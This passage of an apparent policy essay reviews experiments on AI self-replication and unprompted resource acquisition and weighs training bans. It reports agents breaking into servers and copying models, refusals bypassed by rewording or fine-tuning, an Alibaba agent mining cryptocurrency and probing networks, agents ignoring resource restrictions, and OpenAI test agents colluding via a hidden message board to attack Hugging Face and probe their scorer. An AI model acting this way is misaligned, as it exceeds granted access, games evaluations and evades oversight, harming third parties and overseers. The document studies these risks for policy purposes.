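In their study of 12 October 2026, Zhou and Freeman tested general-purpose models on separate parts of the replication process as well as on the whole sequence. This gives a clearer picture of how far the models have got.

In one experiment, Zhou and Freeman tested only whether an AI could start a model on unfamiliar hardware. Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with nine billion parameters, successfully set up a model server on eight of nine types of machine. Tom's Hardware reported that the nine types included small Nvidia boards, Macs, ordinary data-centre servers, a Google AI chip and a gaming PC.

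Running an open model at home often means dealing with conflicting software versions, drivers that don't match the hardware, and too little memory. *Claude团队又搞事*, an article from the Chinese business news site 华尔街见闻, reports that the agent read the error messages and wrote scripts to install whatever was missing. It installed Llama 3.1 8B, not a copy of itself. This is ordinary machine-learning engineering, and companies would pay for an agent that did it well.

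At first, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 45% of its attempts to set up a model on unfamiliar devices. The researchers then let each failed agent pass its notes and error records to a fresh one, and over six generations the success rate rose to between 61% and 84% without any change to the weights. Letting the small model consult Claude Opus 4.8 made no difference, because it could not work out what to ask when it got stuck, 华尔街见闻 reported.

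Another experiment tested whether cheap devices could run a capable model. The researchers used 15 unbranded Android television boxes that cost about $55 each. Gemma 4, a Google model with 26 billion parameters, was far too big for any one box, so they put two of its layers on each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second. People installed the model, so this experiment is evidence about the hardware and not about what any model has learned to do.

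On such hardware, a replicator would spread slowly. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech account of the study, reports preparation times of 28 to 51 hours per device for the smaller model and 71 to 150 hours for the larger one. Anthropic also estimated the capacity of a very large network of boxes, based on Kimwolf, a botnet that had more than two million devices at its peak. In groups of 15, that many devices would run about 133,000 copies of the model, but their combined computing power would be no more than that of about 40 Nvidia H100s. Those chips would cost roughly $1.25 million at 2025 prices, which a small company could afford.

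The test of the whole sequence used eight cloud servers that imitated Android devices. The researchers started an agent on one of them and left it to spread. With GLM-5.2 in control, the agent reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. It again installed Llama 3.1 8B, while GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server.

The researchers had made breaking in easy by using devices that all had a debugging connection with no password, which is true of some cheap boxes but not of most devices. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, reports that Zhou and Freeman therefore regard the results as an upper bound, and quotes their admission that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records the objection that the tests do not show self-replication at all, since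 the controlling model ran elsewhere.

That objection is correct, but it weakens the headlines more than the argument that replication and commercial work require overlapping skills. Because the break-in was made easy and the controlling model stayed on its own server, the task was mostly moving files, installing software, checking that it worked and repeating this on the next machine. This makes the experiment a good test of commercial skills, though a poor one of criminal skills. A general-purpose model completed all of these steps almost without fail.

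Zhou and Freeman also found that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer can do many of the individual steps but make mistakes when they combine them. These models seem to lack the ability to keep track of what they are doing throughout a long task. ROME's developers were trying to solve the same problem when they changed how they gave credit for long attempts, and their goal was to build a better coding agent.

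### The forecast for the end of 2026

Anthropic's researchers expect small models to match GLM-5.2's performance in these simplified tests by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their historical rate. They think small replicators that carry their own weights may be possible soon after.

This forecast is about a test with unsecured targets, so a small model could meet it in December and still fail to break into a television box with a decent password. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* notes that Anthropic has not demonstrated an autonomous system spreading across real household devices.

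Judged on skill alone, the forecast is not especially bold. In the Palisade experiments, Air and colleagues had already seen a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters break into a deliberately vulnerable server and copy itself there in 33% of attempts. But that model ran on a data-centre processor, and a model that needs one cannot run on a television box. The forecast is harder to meet on cheap hardware, where the model must also be small and able to complete the task at a fraction of a token per second.

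Irregular's tests of GLM-5.3, published in late October, are relevant to the step that Anthropic simplified. The company gave the model 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. Each required it to choose a route, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover when something failed. GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a separate assessment with somewhat different tests, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

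An open-weight model can now sometimes get through a realistic network even when no one has left an easy way in. But success only required getting through at least once, which is a generous standard, and the model still failed in ten of the 13 scenarios. GLM-5.3 is also Z.ai's flagship and not a small model, so its results are of little use in predicting when a model that fits on household devices could do the same.

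Mythos and GLM-5.3 give some indication of how quickly abilities spread. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and in Anthropic's tests it produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Mythos. If small models follow large ones at a similar speed, Anthropic's date may be off by months but probably not by years. The surest check would be to repeat the eight-device test with the best models under 30 billion parameters at the end of December.

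### What dedicated training could still add

This evidence strongly suggests that permitted training can be enough for much of replication, but does not quite prove it. Z.ai and Alibaba have not published every task on which they trained GLM-5.2 and the Qwen models, and some could closely resemble replication. ROME's training recipe is public, but ROME is not one of the models that replicated in these tests. Still, Pan and colleagues had 11 systems copy themselves in 2025, and it would be surprising if the developers of all 11 had trained them to do it.

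Dedicated training still makes a difference, because a model that picks up a task from general practice will usually get better at it by practising the task itself. ROME's training let it compete with much larger models on the kind of work it had practised, and a developer could presumably do the same for replication. Task-specific information also helped Qwen3.5-9B, whose success rate rose by between 16 and 39 percentage points when it inherited notes about the job. Training would store such lessons in the weights, so every copy would have them.

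The gain from dedicated training depends on the model and the obstacle it faces. GLM-5.2 reached 39 of a possible 40 devices over its five trials, so dedicated training could hardly improve its score on that test. A nine-billion-parameter model that fails more than half the time has much more room to improve, and so does a large model facing a well-defended network. A ban on dedicated training would therefore have the most effect on small models, which are the ones that could hide on household devices, and on attacks against well-defended networks.

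For small models, a ban's effect might not last long. Zhou and Freeman's forecast assumes only that the historical rate of improvement continues, and ordinary commercial training produced most of that improvement. If they are right, a developer who, in October 2026, trained a small model to replicate would have gained perhaps a few months over one who waited for better small models. Governments are unlikely to negotiate a ban that quickly. If small models improve more slowly than forecast, a ban would cause a longer delay.

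Commercial progress gives less reason to expect the skills that have no ordinary use. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes the researchers' list of forms replication might take, including "a model that scams people for compute credits". Such an agent would need to deceive a provider's staff and pass its checks, and shops and cloud customers don't pay for models to be trained in either. Developers might still teach some of these skills by accident. A model learns about fraud from the news and about concealment from security manuals, and a sales agent learns to be persuasive. But a developer who wanted a model to be reliably good at posing as a customer or resisting removal would probably have to train it for that on purpose.

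A direct comparison would measure the difference better than any of these inferences. Researchers could take two copies of the same small model, train one on tasks like ROME's, and give the other the same amount of training with replication exercises mixed in. They would then run both through the eight-device test, once with open connections and once with ordinary defences. The second copy would be the kind of system a ban is meant to prevent, so the experiment would have to be run on an isolated network, either before a ban took effect or under an exemption.

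## Whether replication can be assembled after training

In the best-known replication experiments, researchers took models that anyone could download or rent, put them in a harness and told them to copy themselves. Nobody trained the models to replicate, but many succeeded. A developer could therefore obey a ban on replication training and still release a model that someone else turns into a replicator.

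### What a harness adds

When a model writes a command, its harness runs the command and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This loop lets the model work on one task for hours and correct its mistakes.

The loop doesn't need much software. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, gave their agents three tools: one to run a command, one to read messages from a program in the background, and one to declare the task finished. Written instructions required the model to state, before each action, what it understood, what was missing, what it had learned and what it would do next. The weights and the harness's code were in one folder, so the agent could inspect everything it had to copy.

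A rule about training doesn't cover the harness, the software that runs a model in a loop. People who write harnesses may not have replication in mind, since the same loop lets a coding agent repair a program. The only person who intends the model to copy itself may be the user who gives it that goal.

### One harness, 32 models

In the 2024 study, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B ten times each. They told the agent in one sentence to start a copy of itself on the same machine, then did not intervene. Qwen succeeded nine times and Llama five. In three trials the Llama agent could not work out how to replicate. Its mistakes included leaving out the running model the copy needed and starting a dummy server in the model's place.

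OpenAI and Google had recently reported that their own, generally stronger models could complete few of the steps. Pan and colleagues followed the companies' approach but added more planning to the harness, which may explain part of the difference. The companies had also set different tasks, and copying to the same machine is about the easiest form of replication. The result is now mostly of historical interest.

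The 2025 study by Pan and colleagues was harder and much broader. The agent had to log in to a service with credentials that the researchers supplied, and the service then gave it a container, which is a sealed-off software environment that behaves like a separate machine. The container lacked some of the necessary software, and the researchers had deliberately left items off the list of what to install. Models with more than 30 billion parameters had two hours and smaller ones 40 minutes. (The study's text speaks of thirty models from eight families, but its table lists 32 from nine, which fits the 32 systems in its results.)

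The best performers, a 123-billion-parameter Mistral model and Qwen2.5 32B, each succeeded in seven of ten trials. Qwen2.5 14B succeeded in three. All 32 models used the same harness, so the harness can't explain why 11 of them succeeded and 21 didn't. General ability explains more of the difference. Success rose with a model's score on LiveBench, a broad test of reasoning, coding and language (correlation 0.69), and no model with an average score below 39 succeeded. But each model had only ten trials, and a model that succeeds 10% of the time will fail all ten about 35% of the time, so a few of the 21 may have had the ability too.

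It is less clear how much the harness itself contributed. Pan and colleagues call it generic, with no special design for dangerous abilities. But the Fudan group's project page, *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*, credits the group's success to "a novel capability elicitation technique". A government might hope to control such a technique if replication needs it, but not if any decent agent software will do.

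### Coding agents that install a model

The May 2026 experiments by Air and colleagues are better evidence on this point because the researchers ran the open-weight models in existing harnesses for programmers. These were Codex CLI and Qwen Code CLI, publicly available programs that let a model write and run code. The researchers switched off the human approval step. Claude and GPT models got a custom harness whose only tool was a command line. Nobody fine-tuned any model for replication or adapted a harness to a particular open-weight model.

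Each attempt had to end with a working model on a server that the agent had broken into. The Qwen agents copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT agents had no access to theirs, so they installed the weights of Qwen3.5-122B. The 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore measures how well it sets up another developer's model, not whether it can copy itself.

The published rates also leave out every run in which the model refused, which makes a big difference for some models:

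| Model in control | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success, refusals excluded | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

The rate over all runs is the better guide to what happens when a person simply asks.

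Each model had only 36 counted runs, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 18% for Opus 4 and from about 65% to 90% for Opus 4.6. The improvement is still real. Opus 4 took full control of the server in all 36 of its runs, but moved the weights in only eight and had a working copy in two. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of its 36 runs, moved the weights in all 35, and had a working copy in 29. Breaking in was therefore already easy for the older model, at least on these very weak servers. Claude got better at moving and starting a large model, which is ordinary machine-learning engineering that Anthropic could still teach under any replication ban.

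For Qwen3.5-122B, the harness was a weak point. One agent broke in, then handed over to a second agent to do the copying. The first took control in 30 of 47 runs, but the second found the model's files in only 12. Air and colleagues attribute failures after the handover mostly to the agent running out of context (the amount of text a model can take in at once) or to file transfers timing out, rather than to the model's limits. Better software could fix both problems, so the published rates for open-weight models probably understate what the same weights could do.

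The chain across three continents used Qwen3.6-27B and ran from a starting machine through three targets. Each copy received the original prompt and started the next attack, until the researchers stopped the experiment after the third copy. The chain was a demonstration, and the researchers measured success rates separately with Qwen3.5-122B on three machines, each with a different weakness. Excluding refusals, the agent succeeded in 19% of attempts at the first machine, 9% at the second and 6% at the third.

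Whether a population would grow from such copies depends on how many attempts each one gets. At a 33% success rate, a copy needs about three attempts to replace itself before someone removes it. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes a simulator, also from the Palisade team, in which Opus produces 13,000 copies in twelve hours. The researchers call this an upper limit because the simulator assumes an endless supply of weak targets. Growth that fast also seems to require every copy to be as capable as Opus, but in the experiment Opus installed Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeds far less often. If each copy made one attempt every 50 minutes and succeeded 19% of the time, one copy would become about a dozen in twelve hours.

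The agents also didn't have to look for victims, because the prompt named the server. Air and colleagues think finding reachable, vulnerable machines with suitable GPUs is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory, and they didn't test it.

### A worm built around an unmodified model

Guan and colleagues instead built a harness for replication. Their worm, published in June 2026, runs on an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one data-centre GPU. They didn't fine-tune the model. Models of this size lose track of what they have tried and make coding mistakes. Zhou and Freeman later found similar weaknesses in small models.

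The worm's harness makes up for this. It splits the job into phases, gives the model only the information it needs in each, keeps a record of failed attempts, and provides ready-made tools for fiddly tasks such as installing the agent's software on a new machine. Without such tools, the agent kept making errors during installation, but with them it launched a copy on 88% of the machines it had taken over.

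A harness can also supply knowledge that the model never learned. Guan and colleagues added three machines whose flaws became public only after the model's training ended, and let the worm read published information about them during the run. The worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Removing dangerous material from the training data would not have prevented this.

In the main seven-day runs, the worm spread to 20.4 of 33 hosts on average and took about five days to reach half the network. That is far slower than WannaCry, and none of the hosts ran software that would detect or block an attack.

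The 20.4 copies were agents, not AI systems that could each survive alone. Only five of the 33 hosts counted as having a GPU, and even on those five the worm didn't install a new model during the main runs. To save hardware, the researchers had every agent send its queries to a shared pool of GPUs. In a separate test on machines with real GPUs, the worm copied and started the whole system, including the model, in 68.8% of 32 attempts.

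A good harness and a good model can probably each make up for some weakness in the other. Guan and colleagues conclude that such systems are limited by the design of the harness rather than the model's raw ability, but that is too strong as a general rule. Changing the model while keeping the harness raised success from zero to 70% in the 2025 Fudan study and from 6% to 81% in the Claude runs. Whichever matters more, a training ban is poorly suited to preventing replication, because companies would keep improving their models for permitted reasons, and writing a harness isn't training.

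### Copying the agent but not the model

An agent can also copy itself without moving any model weights, and such a copy can be very small. In OpenClaw, an open-source harness that became hugely popular in early 2026, agents are distinguished from one another by a few text files containing their personality, instructions and memory, roughly 50 kilobytes in all. The thinking happens in a language model, often a commercial one, which the harness calls over the internet.

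Suppose an owner gives her agent the password to her cloud account and asks for a second copy. The agent creates a server, downloads the harness, copies its text files to the server and starts the program. It doesn't need to find GPUs, because the cheapest kind of server is enough. The 119-gigabyte weights file in the Palisade tests is more than two million times larger than the agent's text files.

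The copy is less dangerous than a model running on hijacked machines, because the model's provider can still cut it off. The likely harm is closer to that of ordinary malware, such as fraud, spam and stolen computing time. But the cut-off may not be permanent, because OpenClaw can work with different models. An agent that loses one provider could switch to another, or to an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw, and continue with the same memory and goals but somewhat different abilities.

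Text files are also easier to change than weights. An agent can rewrite its own instructions before it passes them on, and versions that happen to spread better will become more common. No one has measured how fast this would happen, or whether it would happen at all outside a laboratory.

This kind of replication needs very little skill, so it may well appear in the wild before the other kind. A training ban gives regulators no way to act against it, because the developer trained a lawful model, the provider runs that model on its own servers, and only a set of notes spreads. The companies that rent out the servers and the model are in a much better position to act.

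Most copies in the worm experiment were also of this type, except that the model they relied on was meant to run on captured machines rather than at a company. Guan and colleagues kept the worm from using any commercial accounts it might find because they wanted to show that it could do without them.

### When the copying is itself training

A training ban would clearly cover one form of replication, in which a model trains its own offspring. Hintze (2026) built language models that do this in *Self-Replicating Language Models*. The parent writes out a program that builds a new model and trains it on the program's own text. The new model can then write out the same program.

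The first of these models had about 1.2 million parameters and could only reproduce. Of the 20 offspring that Hintze sampled in each generation, 14 or 15 were exact copies, and the rest had fatal errors. He also asked other models to write such a program. Five of the nine flagship models produced one that worked, as did two of seven mid-sized open-weight models. None of the eighteen smaller models he ran locally did.

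A capable model can't realistically reproduce this way, because its offspring would have to learn everything the parent knows. When Hintze tried a version of this with a real model of only 0.6 billion parameters, training one offspring took billions of tokens and days of GPU time, and it still inherited only part of the parent's knowledge. Copying the weights file takes little compute and reproduces the model exactly. A dangerous system would therefore have the least reason to use the method that most clearly counts as training for replication.

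### Holding back the weights

Drafters could extend a training ban to cover what developers do with a finished model. The strongest extension would limit the release of open weights. Every independent copy in the Fudan, Palisade and worm experiments ran on open weights, so this limit would at least target something replication needs.

It comes too late for the models in those experiments. In some of the Palisade runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, the main public site for such files, instead of copying them from its own machine. Hugging Face could take a model down, but the copies people have already downloaded would remain.

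The limit is also hard to set. Qwen2.5 14B came out in September 2024 and replicated in three out of ten trials when it had access to the target. A rule strict enough to cover every model that can do this would forbid most of the useful open-weight models of the past two years, along with the research and small businesses that depend on them. A looser rule that covered only models able to break into well-defended networks would not restrict today's models, which would keep getting more dangerous as people wrote better harnesses for them.

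Still, a release limit would do more than the training ban alone. A closed model such as Opus 4.6 is good at installing models on other machines, but it can only install models whose weights it can get. If the best public model stayed at the level of Qwen3.5-122B, so would the installed models, and each generation would have as much difficulty spreading as the last. The benefit would last only as long as every important developer kept to the limit. The Chinese companies Alibaba and Z.ai made the open-weight models that did much of the replicating in these tests, so an American rule would achieve little without China's cooperation.

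### Requiring models to refuse

A milder extension would require developers to train their models to refuse to replicate. This would have been new in 2024. Pan and colleagues recorded no refusals in their trials, and suspected that neither Meta nor Alibaba had given its model any safety training on the subject.

Newer models do refuse, but inconsistently. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of the runs against the first Palisade target, none of the 114 against the second, and 78% of those against the third. Qwen3.6-35B refused none of its 31 runs. Most of the Qwen models' refusals were about the break-in, which they called unauthorised access, and Air and colleagues could often avoid a refusal by describing the task differently. A person who wants a replicator can also try again. If a model refuses 62% of the time and each attempt is independent, ten attempts will produce at least one run without a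 refusal more than 99% of the time.

Refusals are more useful against unsupervised copies, because a copy on a captured server has no one to reword the task for it. Counting refusals lowers Qwen3.5-122B's success rate at the first target from 19% to 7%, so a chain of such copies would be far more likely to die out. Refusals are also more useful against an agent that nobody told to replicate. In the Shanghai tests, where agents kept an online service running, Liu and colleagues found that some highly capable models never scaled beyond safe limits, while others of similar ability copied themselves without restraint. They attributed the difference to guardrails. Within a model family, larger models tended to be riskier, and models that reasoned explicitly before acting tended to be more restrained. Developers can apparently train for restraint without making models less capable, so a refusal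 requirement is worth having even if it does little against a determined criminal.

When a model's weights are open, somebody can fine-tune the restraint away. Guan and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls the machine can also rewrite prompts automatically until the model complies. Someone may also remove the refusals without meaning to. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes controlled experiments from September 2026 in which a coding agent was doing routine maintenance on an application that ran on an open-weight model. Without being told to train anything, the agent fine-tuned the model and replaced it with the new version, which future instances of the agent would also run on. The experiments showed that this kind of training can remove refusals. The agent had access to the weights, training tools and a way to deploy the result, which many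 agents don't have.

A law could forbid removing a model's refusals, and an honest company would comply. The law would be very hard to enforce against anyone else, because people can fine-tune a model on a single rented machine and the modified model looks like any other file.

Refusals last better in closed models because the company can retrain the model, add filters and close accounts, but the result still depends on how the request is made. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote all of the replicating programs in Hintze's experiments while working as his coding agent, yet Anthropic's content filter blocked his direct request for one. His tiny models were harmless, so the coding agent was arguably right to help and the filter too strict. A closed model's weights stay with the company, so a refusal rule for closed models would mainly stop them from installing other people's open-weight models. The rule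 would be weakest in the open-weight models that can copy their own weights to another machine.

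## Whether resource acquisition arises without being trained for

Computing power, money and access help with almost any task, so an agent trained only to finish its work might learn to take them. A ban on training aimed at replication or resource acquisition rests on the assumption that a system will do these things only if trained to, so a developer could obey the ban and still produce an agent that uses other people's servers without permission. Theorists made this argument long before anyone could test it, and there is now some evidence from real training and testing systems.

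### From a chess robot to stolen computers

In the 2008 paper "The Basic AI Drives", the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that an AI can develop aims its designers never gave it, because those aims are useful for most goals. He imagined a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. More computing power would let it examine more moves, so it has a reason to get more. It can't win if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, and copies on other machines would help. Omohundro concluded that, unless its designers took special precautions, the robot would try to break into other computers, copy itself and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

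For the argument to hold, the robot must pursue a fairly stable goal, look far enough ahead to see how extra computing power would help, be able to get that power, and be willing to do so without permission. Stockfish, a chess program that beats every human, does not try to obtain more processors because the only actions it can choose are chess moves, while a language-model agent with a command line has far more options.

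### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Alexander Turner and colleagues turned part of Omohundro's argument into mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), presented at a major machine-learning conference in 2021. They describe the world as a set of states that an agent moves between by choosing actions. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible over time.

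A state's "power" is, roughly, the reward an optimal agent could expect from that state, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose the agent can choose among *k* final outcomes, and the reward for each is a random number between 0 and 1. The best outcome is worth *k*/(*k* + 1) on average, which is 1/2 with one outcome, 2/3 with two and 3/4 with three. Having more options makes a state more powerful because at least one of them is more likely to earn a high reward under whichever reward function the agent has.

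Suppose the agent can end up in any of ten states, one of which is being switched off. If ten different rewards are randomly assigned to these states, one to each, the largest goes to "off" one time in ten. In the other nine cases, an optimal agent avoids being switched off. The theorems generalise this counting. If one action leaves open equivalents of all the outcomes that another does, and others too, then at least as many ways of assigning the rewards favour the first action as favour the second.

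This doesn't make it true by definition that most goals favor seeking power. An appendix to the paper describes a small world in which one move leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the first move is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), repeats the example.

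Critics dispute how well the theorems apply to real systems. Trained models are not optimal, although Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed in 2022 that similar results hold for many non-optimal decision rules. A more serious problem is that developers keep training a model until it behaves as they want, rather than picking its goals at random, so the share of all possible goals that favour power may be a poor guide to the goals a model ends up with. Turner himself argued in 2022 that reward shapes a model's habits during training but need not become the model's goal.

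In 2024 the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow questioned whether a tendency to keep options open implies a tendency to acquire resources. He found that an agent with randomly chosen desires would lean towards choices that leave it more choices later, but not towards acquiring resources in general. Although resources usually bring options, getting them takes time and can provoke a response. The theorems make unprompted resource acquisition plausible, but they don't show how often any particular model will attempt it.

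### When a reward for finishing favours taking more

A simple scoring rule can create the same incentive, even without assuming random goals. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for completing a task and nothing otherwise, and each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success. With enough computing power for five attempts, it succeeds 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). If it seizes enough for 20 attempts, it succeeds 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). Rewarding only completion therefore favours seizing the extra computing power unless the expected penalty exceeds about 0.47 of the reward.

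The expected penalty is the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If the developer's monitoring catches one seizure in ten, the penalty has to be more than 4.7 times the reward for the task.

The incentive to acquire resources also depends on how hard the task is. When each attempt has a 50% chance, five attempts succeed 97% of the time, so extra computing power can add only about three percentage points. When the task is impossible, extra computing power doesn't help because no honest attempt can succeed. Any way of cheating that might work is then worth trying unless the developer penalises it.

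Training can teach an agent to take extra resources even if the agent never makes this calculation. If the agent takes them once, by chance or through reasoning, in an attempt that earns reward, training can make it more likely to do so again. This can happen only if the training environment leaves extra resources within the agent's reach, and the developer may see only that the model is getting better at its tasks.

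### What Alibaba's firewall caught

Alibaba's developers encountered unprompted resource acquisition while building ROME. *Let It Flow* reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations, all coming from the team's own training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some resembled cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital coins by doing calculations. The team first suspected a badly configured network or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred over several runs, with no clear pattern in their timing.

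The team compared the times of the alerts with its training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes when the agent was using tools and running code, and the team found in the logs that the agent had started the steps that led to it. In one case the agent opened a connection from an Alibaba server to an outside address, which could have let someone get around the firewall. It also diverted graphics processors from training to mining, which raised the team's costs and exposed it to legal risk. None of this was in the agent's task instructions or needed to complete the tasks. The team called these behaviours "instrumental side effects" of letting an agent use tools on its own under reinforcement learning.

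"Instrumental" and "side effect" are hard to reconcile here, because instrumental behaviour helps an agent reach its goal and a side effect doesn't. Mining would be instrumental if the agent did it to buy something it needed for its task, but the report mentions no attempt to spend the coins, and mining took up processors that the training could have used. The probing is easier to explain as instrumental, since an agent that needs a missing file might look for it wherever it can reach.

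### Whether training caused it

Showing that reinforcement learning caused the mining would have required a control run of the model from before reinforcement learning, on the same tasks in the same environments. *Let It Flow* reports no such run. It also doesn't report the number of episodes or whether the attempts that involved mining earned more reward than the others.

Mining is very unlikely to have earned reward directly, because the scoring rule for a programming task typically checks whether the program passes its tests. But training can strengthen useless behavior that occurs in successful attempts. If an attempt mined coins and also repaired the program, the reward for the repair might have strengthened the mining too.

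The agent might also have learned about mining from its training data. The developers drew on more than 20,000 code repositories and on command-line sessions from programmers' forums. Mining software is common on public code sites, so a model could easily have learned that people with spare graphics processors sometimes run it. It is also unclear which model was responsible, because the team was running several models to generate records of agents at work when the incident happened, and the account refers only to "the agent".

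Outside interference is harder to rule out than the team's investigation suggests. A booby-trapped software package would act only while the agent was running code, because a hidden miner starts when somebody installs or runs the package. An ordinary intruder would have had no reason to limit activity to those times. Criminals often distribute miners in such packages. A contaminated package is a weaker explanation for the outside connection if the agent wrote that command itself. The team could probably settle much of this by publishing the commands and the account that was to receive the coins. If the account already belonged to known criminals, the most likely cause would be contaminated software or a copied script. It would be far more worrying if the agent had opened the account for itself.

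There is good evidence that an agent's actions led to the mining without anyone asking for it, but not that reinforcement learning taught the agent to mine. The team responded by building tasks with hidden security traps, such as a chance to alter protected system files while editing code, and training the model on examples that avoided the traps. The team left a more systematic investigation for later.

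### Agents told to leave resources alone

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, ran more controlled tests at Shanghai AI Laboratory. They report that over half of the 21 model variants tested had a "pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled self-replication". They were counting agents that made more copies than their task needed, not agents that tried to escape.

The paper includes the tests that Liu and colleagues also reported in 2026, in which an automated process kept shutting down copies of an online service. It adds a milder test in which the agent had to restore an overloaded service, for which three copies were enough. Fourteen of the 21 variants started more than three in at least one of their ten runs. Qwen2.5 72B did so in every run, while the three Claude variants never did. Starting copies was the right response to the overload, so the agents that started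 too many wasted resources but did not disobey their instructions.

The researchers then gave four models the same job of making the service healthy again, but the agent was "not permitted to consume or interfere with any cluster resources". In another version, they warned the agent that it would be shut down and replaced if it failed.

| Model | Runs with a new copy: no restriction | Resources forbidden | Forbidden, with shutdown warning |
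|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Qwen3-32B, without step-by-step reasoning | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Zhang and colleagues write that the Claude models complied perfectly, but by their own figures Claude Sonnet 4 ignored the restriction every time. They also see a worrying sign of self-preservation in o4-mini's response to the shutdown warning, but this was only one extra run out of ten, which could easily be chance.

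The effect of the restriction is much better evidence. The instructions conflicted, since an overloaded service generally needs more resources, so the agents had to choose between finishing the job and staying within their permission. Two of the four models almost always finished the job. The stakes were low, because the agents were only adding copies to a cluster they already ran on, and none of the models is newer than mid-2025. Still, the two models acquired resources as a means to an end, though their developers are not known to have trained them to do so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet obeyed the restriction in all ten runs, so the tendency isn't inevitable in a capable model.

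### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 a much larger group of agents faced a similar conflict. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Each agent had to break into a program through one particular flaw. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way, so many agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure everything the models could do.

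OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages in a shared system for installing software. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. The agents used login details accidentally exposed online and took over a cloud test environment rented by another company's customer. OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

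The agents obtained computing power, credentials and access that nobody had granted them, which is a clear case of resource acquisition. METR's main findings include no attempt by an agent to copy its own weights, so this was not replication.

METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be seeking information about how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, they worked out how to calculate the secret codes that served as proof of a successful break-in. But they expected the scorer to also check the record of their actions and reject a code they had obtained the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check. The agents could have submitted the codes and received full marks, so they didn't need the information they attacked another company to get. OpenAI describes the motive a little differently, as an attempt to find solutions to the tasks. On both accounts, the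 agents sought access to get a better score.

The agents mostly discussed hard tasks, which fits the reward example. An agent that can already solve its task has little to gain from other people's computers. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the hardest 22%.

Other parts of the agents' behaviour fit the theory less well. Omohundro expected goal-directed systems to protect themselves, but some of these agents volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their chances. One with a large remaining budget agreed to end its run early so that others could learn about the scorer. It reasoned that its prospects were already close to zero, which a selfish agent might also conclude, but other agents had pressed it to make the sacrifice for the group. METR found that agents joined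 the attack partly from a general inclination to help their peers, even though they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task.

METR's account has limits. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could remove confidential details. Because there were about 1,300 very long transcripts, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read them. METR warns that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. This makes the conclusions about the agents' motives less certain than those about their actions.

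### What the research model had practised

The break-ins began in training, about two months before the attack. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on the internet, but it had no internet access. OpenAI had made the task impossible by accident. The agent tried to get outside access through the software-installation system and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note in that system asking whether anyone had a file it needed. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the system to reach the internet.

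OpenAI reports that the research model behind most of the attack was in training while the message board and the unintended internet access existed. If an agent used forbidden access to get a missing file and then completed its task, the reward would have strengthened the forbidden step along with the permitted ones. This is the mechanism in the reward example, and OpenAI has the records to check whether it happened.

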